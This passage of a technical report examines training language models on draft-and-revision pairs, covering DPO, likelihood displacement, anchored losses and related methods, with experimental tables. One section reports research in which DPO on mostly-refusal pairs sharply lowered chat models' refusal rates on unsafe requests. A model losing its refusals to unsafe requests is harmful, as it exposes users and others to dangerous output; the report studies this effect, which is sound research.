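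A strong user edits for every preference on the list, while a weak user edits for a random subset each time. The same response fully satisfies both, but the weak user's edits make slower progress toward it. Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user. They tested the trained models on 200 new requests, always with a strong user, and repeated each run three times.

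The cost is the number of words that the user inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of words in the response. A cost of 1 means the user made as many changes as the response had words. The table shows average costs, so lower is better. The columns show which kind of user supplied the training data.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
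| Base model, no training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and fine-tuning losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The fine-tuning results largely matched the theory. On summaries, fine-tuning cut the cost by more than 40% with edits from a strong user and barely at all with edits from a weak one, though the weak-user result varied a lot between runs. On emails, the kind of user made little difference. DPO did better than fine-tuning with the weak user's edits on both tasks, which also matches the theory, but on summaries the gap was smaller than the variation between runs.

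DPO on a strong user's summaries is the exception. The trained model needed more editing than the model before training, 1.08 compared with 0.95. The result held up when Misra and colleagues had a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, play the user at test time, where the amount of editing was 0.965 after DPO and 0.85 without training. The guarantee gives no reason to expect better edits to produce a worse model.

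Misra and colleagues found that models trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they ran out of space, so they cut off any response that started repeating itself. But the models trained on both losses had the same tendency, and one had the lowest cost in the table. A likelier explanation is that the strong user made the same kinds of edit to nearly every summary. Someone who wants bullet points adds them and hardly ever removes them, so the edits go one way and the margins have no natural limit. The fine-tuning loss would help because it keeps pulling the model toward complete texts that the user accepted, much as it did in the translation experiment by Berger and colleagues. No experiment in the paper separates these explanations.

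Adding the fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss wasn't always best. On emails from a weak user, the combination barely improved on the base model, whereas DPO alone cut the amount of editing by nearly a third. Misra and colleagues suspect the problem was the weight on the fine-tuning loss, which they chose by how well each model predicted 200 held-out edits. That measure may not be a good guide to how heavily users will edit the model's own responses.

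Their other combination keeps the separately trained models, including the one trained on both losses, and uses a bandit algorithm to choose among them for each request. The algorithm tries them all, then increasingly picks the ones whose outputs users edit least. It was not the best method in any column, because it sends some requests to poor models, but its worst shortfall was only 0.159, practically the same as the 0.161 for adding the losses and far below the 0.87 for DPO alone.

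No human took part in these tests. The simulated users had fixed lists of preferences, so their edits were probably more uniform than those of real people, which would make one-way editing more common in the tests than in practice.

### Learning from partial improvements

Coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, introduced well before DPO, needs no balance between edits in opposite directions. In each round, the system shows the user a response $y_t$, and the user returns a somewhat better one, $\bar y_t$. One of their examples is a reader who corrects parts of a machine-translated wiki page. The user has a measure of quality, $U$, which the system never sees. Let $y_t^*$ be the best possible response. The condition on the user is

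$$U(x_t, \bar y_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(U(x_t, y_t^*) - U(x_t, y_t)\big) - \xi_t.$$

$\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the user achieves. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the edit has to close a tenth of the gap between the response and the best one. The nonnegative term $\xi_t$ allows for failures. If the best response is 10 points better and the edit makes the text 2 points worse, then at $\alpha = 0.1$ the failure has size 3. Leaving an imperfect response unchanged also counts as a failure, of size 1 in this example.

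A reviser who only improves texts is the worst case for the balance equation but an ideal case for this condition, provided that each edit closes enough of the gap between the draft and the best response. The failures are then all zero. The condition compares each revision only with its own draft and the best response, so it doesn't matter what the reviser would have done with a different draft.

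The learning algorithm, called the preference perceptron, is very simple. It describes each response by a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, and gives each number a weight. The system shows the response with the highest weighted total. When the user returns an edit, the system adds the difference between the two descriptions to the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, \bar y_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t).$$

Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that the user's true measure of quality is also a weighted total, with unknown weights $w_*$. They then bound the average regret, which is how far the system's responses fall short of the best ones over $T$ rounds:

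$$\text{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible size of a description. Suppose that $R$ and $\lVert w_*\rVert$ are both 1, so that quality runs from −1 to 1. After 10,000 rounds with no failures, the average shortfall is at most 0.04 if users close half the gap each time, and at most 0.2 if they close a tenth of it. Failures that average 0.01 add 0.02 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and that part doesn't shrink with more rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general. A weaker version of the condition, in which the edit only has to help on average over the changes the user might have made to that draft, gives the same bound on expected regret.

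The researchers checked the condition with records of 16 students who each used Google to answer ten questions. They made each "revision" themselves by moving the results that the student had clicked to the top of the list, and five assessors separately judged how relevant each result was. The new order was better for about 60% of the searches, worse for about 10% and equally good for the other 30%, mostly because the order hadn't changed. The pattern also held for students whose results had been deliberately scrambled, so the quality of the draft mattered less than one might expect.

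In simulations on web-search data from Yahoo, regret was higher when users closed at least a tenth of the gap than when they closed all of it, but much less than ten times as high. The weaker edits often closed more than the required tenth. With noisier feedback, the algorithm also beat a ranking method that repeatedly retrained on all the pairs collected so far, and it took 30 minutes compared with about 20 hours. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) later applied the same reasoning to people correcting robots and reached the same worst-case rate.

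The guarantee doesn't carry over to a stored set of revision pairs because its proof requires the system to always show the response it currently scores highest. The total quality that users add over all the rounds equals the inner product of the learned weights and the true weights $w_*$, which is at most $\lVert w_*\rVert$ times the norm of the learned weights. That norm grows no faster than $2R\sqrt{T}$, because the user's edit never scores higher than the displayed response under the current weights, so the update can't push further in a direction the system already favours.

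With fresh drafts, the pressure to use a trait fades once the model has learned it. If users want bullet points and the model now writes them, users stop adding them, so their edits no longer teach the model to use more. If the model overdoes it, users who want fewer will delete some, and the updates will teach it to use fewer. A stored dataset contains none of these later edits, so DPO keeps rewarding bullet points on the same pairs, even if the model now uses them in every answer. Amazon's archive of corrections to older translation systems is even further from what the proof requires, because the model in training didn't write those drafts.

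## How training treats two nearly identical texts

After Pokharel and colleagues used DPO to train Llama on translators' post-edits, the model favoured the drafts less strongly than before. The post-edits may have become more likely, or both texts may have become less likely, the drafts more so. The DPO loss can be the same in both cases, and the difference matters most when the two texts share nearly all their words, as a draft and its revision often do.

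### The gradient, word by word

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss. For one pair, the DPO gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big].$$

The first sum pushes up every token of the revision, and the second pushes down every token of the draft. If both texts open with the same words, both sums contain the same terms for that opening, since each token follows the same context, and those terms cancel exactly. In the German example at the start of this report, everything through "Feigling und" cancels. DPO pushes "Verräter" up and "Turncoat" down, and it also acts on the full stop and the end-of-text marker, which follow different words in the two texts.

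After the first edit, identical words no longer cancel, because they follow different contexts. Suppose an editor changes "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia" to "I think Canberra is the capital of Australia". Here are some invented probabilities before and after training:

| | Draft, before | Draft, after | Revision, before | Revision, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I think | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
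| Sydney / Canberra | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| is the capital of | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Australia | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Whole text | 0.0240 | 0.0015 | 0.0380 | 0.0152 |

"Australia" is less likely in the draft than in the revision because "Sydney is the capital of" could also continue with "New South Wales". DPO pushes the word's probability down in the draft and up in the revision. The network represents the two contexts similarly, so these pushes partly cancel.

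The draft ends up 16 times less likely than before and the revision 2.5 times less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin has grown from 0 to 0.19 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.605, so by DPO's measure this is progress. The fall in the probability of "I think" from 0.20 to 0.05 more than accounts for the revision's decline, but the loss would be 0.605 at any probability of "I think". DPO doesn't directly change the probability of the opening, but that probability depends on the same parameters as everything else, and the loss does nothing to keep it from changing.

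The two texts share the same context up to the edited word, so DPO's direct effect there is to raise the raw score of "Canberra", lower that of "Sydney" by the same amount, and leave all other words' scores unchanged. After the edited word, DPO also lowers the probability of the draft's words in contexts that don't occur in the revision. Lowering one word there raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of them gains the most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It gets stronger as the rejected text becomes less likely, and after long training both texts lose probability to outputs that were already likely.

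### When both texts lose probability

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give the condition for this. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts. One small DPO step changes those log-probabilities by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big),$$

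where $C$ is positive. The revision loses probability whenever the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. If $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 = 1$, $\lVert g_l\rVert^2 = 4$ and the inner product is 1.5, the revision falls by $0.5C$ and the draft by $2.5C$, and the difference still grows by $2C$. In simplified settings, Yuan and colleagues prove that the inner product rises as the texts share more tokens. They also observed that the rejected text often has the larger gradient, which is the case where both fall.

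Pal and colleagues had reported the problem earlier in 2024. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal's group saw the chosen response lose probability under DPO when the two texts in each pair were only a few edits apart.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and showed that it doesn't need long texts or large datasets. They trained models on one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. For Gemma-2B, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to variants such as "yes".

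A model with one adjustable number shows how a preference for "No" can produce "Yes". Suppose the number controls how negative the answer is, with "Never" twice as negative as "No" and "Yes" as positive as "No" is negative. The only way to favour "No" over "Never" is to become less negative. Each step in that direction multiplies the weight of "No" by $e^{-1}$, "Never" by $e^{-2}$ and "Yes" by $e$:

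| | No | Never | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 15% | 5% | 5.3 |
| After one step | 65.3% | 4.5% | 30.2% | 14.5 |
| After two steps | 22.5% | 0.6% | 76.9% | 39.4 |

Real models have thousands of such directions, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same principle applies. A word gains probability if its vector in the model's output layer points the same way as the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. When the two words mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and what is left may point toward something unrelated or opposite.

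In a more practical test, the researchers trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and the preference labels favoured refusals, but on over 70% of the requests both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals did similar damage. None of these were revision pairs, but a model that revises its own refusals would produce similar ones.

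To predict which pairs cause trouble, Razin and colleagues add up the network's internal representations at each position in the text. With $S_w$ and $S_l$ for the sums over the chosen and rejected texts, their centered hidden embedding similarity is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2,$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. If a light edit leaves the sum unchanged, the score is 0. If the draft's sum points the same way but is a quarter longer, as it might be when an editor cuts a fifth of the text, the score is positive, at $0.25\,\lVert S_w\rVert^2$. By this measure, edits that shorten a text are riskier than edits that lengthen it. Razin and colleagues did notice that the rejected text was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, though nobody seems to have tested the prediction on revisions.

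The ranking by CHES matched the size of the displacement perfectly in groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested, predicted almost nothing. But UltraFeedback is poorly suited to testing the effect of small edits, because different models wrote its answers separately. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) sorted its pairs by edit distance in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, and even the closest sixth had a distance of 0.57, where 0 means identical. The finding by Pal and colleagues may still hold for pairs that differ by one word.

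Researchers still disagree about the cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies identify similar pairs as the cause but measure similarity differently. It also lists studies in which DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning. Few answers to such problems are correct, so probability that moves away from a correct answer will probably go to a wrong one. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) argues instead that the cause is DPO's unnormalized implicit reward, which keeps the loss from fully accounting for responses outside the data.

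*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) examines the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In DPO, a text whose probability has changed by a factor $t$ contributes $t \ln t$ to that penalty, in proportion to its original probability. This contribution is lowest at $t = 1/e$, when the text has fallen to about 37% of its original probability. The paper proves that a penalty can resist displacement only if its lowest point is at $t = 1$ or higher. A loss built on this principle reduced displacement in the paper's experiments and performed about as well as DPO.

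Another theoretical result, from *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), may help explain the repetitive text that Misra and colleagues saw after DPO. It applies to a model that ignores word order and gives each word a fixed score. When both texts in a pair are the same length, words that occur equally often in both cancel out, and DPO moves probability toward texts that only repeat the word that most distinguishes the chosen text. Trained on the Sydney example, such a model would end up writing "Canberra Canberra Canberra". A real language model uses context, so this is at most a partial explanation.

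### Adding a fine-tuning term

The obvious remedy is to add a reward for the revision's own probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The positive number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. It pushes up every word of the revision, including the shared opening that DPO ignores. Pal and colleagues proposed a version called DPO-Positive that acts only when needed. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reproduce the formula, which replaces the DPO margin with

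$$m_{+} = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0, -\hat r(y_w)\big).$$

The last term is zero as long as the revision is at least as likely as it was at the start. If the revision becomes less likely than that, the term multiplies the push on it by $1 + \lambda$. In the Sydney example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the revision's score $\hat r(y_w)$ has fallen to −0.092. The resulting penalty of 0.46 lowers the margin from 0.19 to −0.27, which makes the loss higher than it was before training.

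Both remedies worked in the settings they were designed for, but they aren't safe defaults. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding a fine-tuning term prevented the collapse, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more. Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Plain DPO raised the win rate from 3.7% to 9.4%, while DPO with a fine-tuning term raised it only to 4.3% and DPO-Positive only to 4.5%. Dropping high-CHES pairs also did worse than plain DPO, scoring 8.1% when 90% of the data remained and 6.2% when half did.

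Displacement may be harmless on general chat data, as Razin and colleagues suspected. If the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, a loss term that prevents displacement gives up some of DPO's benefit for no gain.

Pang and colleagues did better by dividing the data. They ran DPO on pairs whose quality ratings were at least half a point apart, then fine-tuned on the chosen answers from the other 7,387 pairs, and reached a win rate of 14.4%. This suggests that when a revision improves a draft only slightly, the model should be fine-tuned on the revision alone. But a small edit doesn't always mean a small gap in ratings. Changing a single digit can make a wrong answer right, and the draft is most useful for training in such cases.

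### Anchored losses

Using a fine-tuning term means assuming that the revision is worth imitating. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that a preference pair can't establish this. Suppose chosen answers typically deserve 8 out of 10, rejected answers 6, and the model's own answers 9. Even if every label is correct, making the chosen answers more likely will make the model worse.

Their anchored preference optimization (APO) has the developer decide which way the chosen text should move. Written with the DPO score $\hat r$, the two main versions are

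$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r(y_w)) + \sigma(\hat r(y_l)),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r(y_w)) - \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big).$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen text above its starting value and lowers that of the rejected text below its own. It is meant for data whose chosen texts are better than what the model would write. APO-down is meant for data whose chosen texts are worse. It lowers the probability of both texts, but lowers that of the rejected text more.

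The two losses also treat shared words differently. APO-zero pushes the revision up with strength $\delta(\hat r(y_w))$ and the draft down with strength $\delta(\hat r(y_l))$, where $\delta(z) = \sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$ is the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.25 at zero and shrinks in both directions. The two strengths are equal at the start, so the pushes on the shared opening cancel, as they do in DPO. Later, if $\hat r(y_l)$ has moved further from zero than $\hat r(y_w)$, the push on the draft is weaker and the net effect is to push the opening up.

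Under APO-down, the gradients that depend on the margin cancel on the shared opening, but the first term of the loss, $\sigma(\hat r(y_w))$, has no matching term for the draft to cancel it. It lowers the opening's probability from the first step, with a strength of $\delta(\hat r(y_w))$. On independently written texts, this mostly reduces the probability of wording that the model can do without. A draft and its light revision share most of their words, including the good ones, and APO-down makes those less likely too.

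D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of its own answers and GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of them, which were mostly better than what Llama would write alone. At its best checkpoint, APO-zero gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. DPO gained 0.55, and APO-down lost 1.05. When Llama was trained on judged pairs whose chosen answers came mostly from weaker models, the order was reversed, and APO-down gained 2.70 points, DPO 1.10 and APO-zero 0.80.

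The theory predicts this result, but APO-zero's advantage over DPO is less certain than it looks. On a later edition of the same test, DPO gained 5.05 points from the revisions and APO-zero gained 5.95. APO-down failed more clearly on good revisions, since its test score fell on both editions. DPO's scores for held-out pairs moved like those of APO-zero early in training and like those of APO-down later, so DPO's effect on a revision depends partly on how long training runs.

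### Weighting the edited words

Other researchers keep the loss and change how much each token counts. Jiang and colleagues multiply the log-ratio of each edited token, in both texts, by

$$1 + \min\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; \delta\Big),$$

where $\delta$ is now a fixed cap rather than a slope, and give all other tokens a weight of 1. The model's current probability for the token sets the weight, so unlikely words count more. With the cap at its best value, about 3, "Sydney" at a probability of 0.50 would get a weight of 3 and "Canberra" at 0.25 a weight of 4. The shared opening has the same weight in both texts and still cancels.

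They tested the weights on pairs in which GPT-4 had revised the rejected answer using the chosen one as a guide. Weighting gave modest gains over plain DPO on the same revisions. Average accuracy rose from 63.4% to 65.1% on question answering and from 49.1% to 49.6% on maths, and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 20.6% to 22.4%. They also divided the revised UltraFeedback pairs into six groups by edit distance and ran plain DPO on each. This score rose from 10.8% for the closest group to 14.3% for the fourth, so plain DPO seems to be less effective on light edits.

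Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, weight only the rejected text. Their models play a therapist talking with an autistic child, and the fault they want to remove is going along with the child's wrong or evasive answers. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite faulty replies with as few changes as possible, or introduce the fault into good replies. The log-probability of the rejected reply then becomes

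$$\sum_t w_t \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t}), \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the token differs from the chosen reply} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the replies share it.} \end{cases}$$

Lai and colleagues explain the weighting as a way to stop DPO from disturbing words unrelated to the fault. But the two replies are identical before the first edit, so under plain DPO the direct upward push from the chosen reply and the direct downward push from the rejected one cancel there. The weights halve the downward push, so on balance training makes the opening more likely. Part of the method's benefit may therefore come from a hidden fine-tuning term. This fits their finding that weighting only the rejected reply gave better overall results than weighting both.

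With the weights, an expert judged 93% of a Qwen model's replies on 182 test dialogues free of the fault, compared with 88% after plain DPO and 57% after fine-tuning alone. The gain over plain DPO was nine dialogues, and it was about twice as large for two other models. Plain DPO also made the Qwen model's replies longer and more repetitive. The average reply grew from 9.5 tokens after fine-tuning to 17.8, and the share of repeated four-token phrases rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. With the weights, replies averaged 7.8 tokens and the share of repeated phrases was 0.3%.

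Lai and colleagues attribute the rambling to DPO having made the end-of-reply marker much less likely where a good reply should stop. Both texts in a pair contain this marker, so DPO pushes its probability up in the chosen text and down in the rejected one. Their training pairs had an average similarity of only 37%, and setting the weight of shared tokens near zero made the model worse.

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with much closer pairs in *TAB-PO*. Their models extract data from text as structured records, and the rejected record may differ from the correct one in a single label. They found that DPO could widen the gap between two records while making some tokens of the correct one less likely. To counter this, they added a fine-tuning term that acts only on tokens of the correct record that the model is unsure about. *GAW-PO* (2026), the newest of these methods, gives each rejected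 token a weight from 0 to 1, where 1 is the same as in DPO. It lowers the weight when penalizing the token is estimated to interfere with the preferred behaviour.

### StalePO and corrections to an outdated system

With all of these token weights, training still favours the revision. This can go wrong with Amazon's post-edits of output from older systems. Dhaipule and colleagues call these stale preferences because the model they wanted to improve, a 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, was already better than the post-edits in most respects.

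They first measured how far each of 24,220 Hindi post-edits was from the old system's translation and from the new model's, using translation edit rate, the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other relative to its length. The average distance was 0.43 from the old translation and 0.52 from the new one. The post-edit was closer to the old translation in 55.3% of cases, closer to the new one in 23.7%, and equally far from both in the rest.

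This confirms that translators corrected the old text instead of starting afresh, but it doesn't show that their post-edits were worse than the new model's output. The paper gives no quality scores for the post-edits. The closest evidence comes from a model fine-tuned to imitate them, which lost 3.3 percentage points on terminology but gained 12.1 on fluency and 1.5 on accuracy. Dhaipule and colleagues had filtered the Hindi post-edits for style and punctuation, so these may have been less stale than the name suggests.

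Their method, StalePO, has a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StalePO}} = \sigma(\tilde r(y_w)) - \sigma\big(\tilde r(y_w) - \tilde r(y_l)\big) + \lambda \max\Big(0, \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\Big),$$

$$\tilde r(y) = \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big).$$

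The first two terms are APO-down, which lowers the probability of both the post-edit and the old translation. The term with $\lambda$ is an anchor that raises the loss if $y_b$, the model's own translation of the source text from before training, becomes less likely. This protects good wording that APO-down would otherwise make less likely. The sum inside $\tilde r$ measures divergence by comparing the probabilities of all possible next words at each position, while a log-ratio only tracks the words that appear in the text. The divergence discourages the model from concentrating probability on a few words at some positions, even when the text's total probability looks fine.

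A Claude model checked 5,000 test translations on seven points, including style, fluency and accuracy. The table shows the change in the Hindi pass rate compared with the untrained model, in percentage points. The last row shows the results from professional translators, who checked 2,000 segments.

| Method | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on post-edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
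| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| APO-down alone | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| DPO with token-level divergence | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| DPO with anchor | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| APO-down with anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |
| StalePO, human judges | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 | +13.8 |

DPO had almost no effect, and APO-down, the anchor and the token-level term each had almost none when used alone. Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary, but APO-down and the anchor achieved half the full gain without the token-level term. The study also didn't test the anchor and the token-level term together without APO-down. The anchor does seem essential, because the other two parts produced almost no gain without it.

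The main drawback is the loss of accuracy, which the human judges also found. Most of the new errors they recorded were minor, usually a stretch of text left untranslated. Amazon's style guide calls for everyday Hindi, which often means writing an English word such as "enter" in Hindi script instead of using the formal Hindi word. Nearly all the training edits moved in that direction, and the model seems to have gone too far. In Turkish, where the researchers hadn't filtered the edits by style, accuracy rose by 1.0 point. The overall gain in Turkish was smaller than in Hindi, at 4.6 points compared with −0.2 for DPO, and no human judges checked it. Amazon doesn't disclose absolute pass rates, so readers can't tell whether the drop in Hindi is large relative to the original number of errors.

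A different model would have ranked first if the models had been scored by their similarity to the post-edits. On BLEU, which counts phrases shared with a reference translation, fine-tuning raised the Hindi score from 37.4 to 45.8, and StalePO lowered it to 36.4.

A revision can therefore be a real improvement on its draft and still be a bad target. A blind comparison of the two wouldn't reveal the problem, because the revision would rightly win. Developers also need to compare a sample of revisions with what the current model writes for the same prompts. If the revisions are usually better, APO-zero or an added fine-tuning term makes sense, and StalePO would be a mistake because it makes good text less likely. If the model's own answers are better in every respect, Dhaipule and colleagues acknowledge that it can learn nothing more from the pairs. StalePO is for the cases in between, where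 an old revision still gets a few things right that the current model gets wrong.

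## Revision pairs against independently judged pairs

A revision and the current model's own output are written separately, which makes them harder to compare than a revision and its draft. A formula from 1927 can be used to estimate how much harder.

### What shared text does for a judge

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, studied how people compare things like weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. He assumed that a judge's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next, so the same judge may prefer A today and B tomorrow. Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, relates the results of such comparisons to a hidden scale of quality:

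$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of two texts on the scale, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the judge's impressions of them, and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions in the same judgement. The number $x_{12}$ translates the share of judgements that text 1 wins into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Solving for that share gives

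$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve instead and has no term for the correlation.

Suppose that one text is better by 0.5 and that both standard deviations are 1:

| Correlation $r$ | How often the better text wins |
|---|---|
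| −0.5 | 61% |
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 87% |

The quality gap is the same in every row. At a correlation of 0.9, most of the variation affects both impressions equally and cancels out when they are compared. To compare the texts as accurately with uncorrelated impressions, the judge would have to read each text ten separate times and average the results.

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, gives two reasons why a judge's impressions of two specimens might be correlated. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both, which makes the correlation $r$ positive. A very good specimen can make the other look worse by contrast, which makes $r$ negative. Thurstone thought this contrast was slight for complicated things like handwriting, and that it was safe to assume $r$ was zero there.

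Shared text is another reason, especially for revisions. If a judge is unsure whether a paragraph on tax law is correct and both texts contain it, the doubt affects the judge's impressions of both equally. The more of the draft a revision keeps, the closer $r$ should be to 1.

The formula applies most directly to blind re-comparison, where it means that judges need fewer votes to detect a real improvement. But a high win rate doesn't mean the improvement was large. Someone who ignored the correlation would read a win rate of 87% as a gap of 1.58, more than three times the true gap of 0.5. A reward model fitted to votes on both kinds of pair would therefore exaggerate the small improvements made by editing relative to the differences between separate answers.

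You can't tell from the votes alone whether impressions of the two items in a pair are correlated. Thurstone pointed out that if every pair has its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than equations, so he assumed a single correlation for the whole set. Cattelan gives an example with three items in which correlated and uncorrelated impressions produce the same win probabilities.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues make a similar argument about the model being trained. A preference label applies to a whole text and doesn't specify which differences between the two texts led to it, so the model may learn from irrelevant ones. They recommend minimal contrasts, pairs that differ in little besides the quality at issue, because these contain fewer irrelevant differences.

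### What a draft and its revision leave out

Minimal contrasts have a cost. Suppose a model writes two answers to a question, A and B, and an editor improves them to A′ and B′. The revision pairs record that A′ beats A and B′ beats B. These two sets of scores fit both facts equally well:

| | A | A′ | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scoring | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Second scoring | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

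Under the first scoring, the unedited B is far better than the edited A′, but under the second, A′ is better. More edits of the same kind can't show which scoring is right, but a single comparison between A and B would help. Cattelan describes the same problem with two separate taste tests of drinks, whose results can be combined only if at least one drink appears in both. The rankings that Meta collected for Llama 3, which place the edited response above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one, contain such a link because the chosen response was compared with an independent one before anyone edited it.

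Pukdee and colleagues turn this idea into a number, which they call connectivity:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}\,(f - g)}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring functions that the model could learn, and $\Delta f$ is the score difference that $f$ gives to a training pair. The numerator measures how much the two functions disagree about the training pairs, and the denominator measures how much their difference varies over the responses on which the model will be tested. Connectivity is the lowest value the fraction can take. In the table, both scorings give each pair a difference of 1, so the numerator is 0. The scorings differ by 4 on A and A′ and agree on B and B′, so the denominator is 4 if all four texts count equally, and connectivity is 0.

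A real reward model is less limited because it scores texts by their features and can generalize from other prompts. If the score is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. It is zero if some feature never differs between the two texts in a pair, since the data then contain no information about that feature's weight. The earlier example of revisers who change only the style has this problem.

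Learning also takes more pairs when connectivity is low. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the learned score differences. The bound is proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the connectivity, and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. A dataset with half the connectivity would therefore need about four times as many pairs to get the same guarantee.

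They also measured connectivity on four real datasets. For each one, they trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs, using fixed text representations from Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested all four on the same UltraFeedback pairs, with labels from a strong reward model:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
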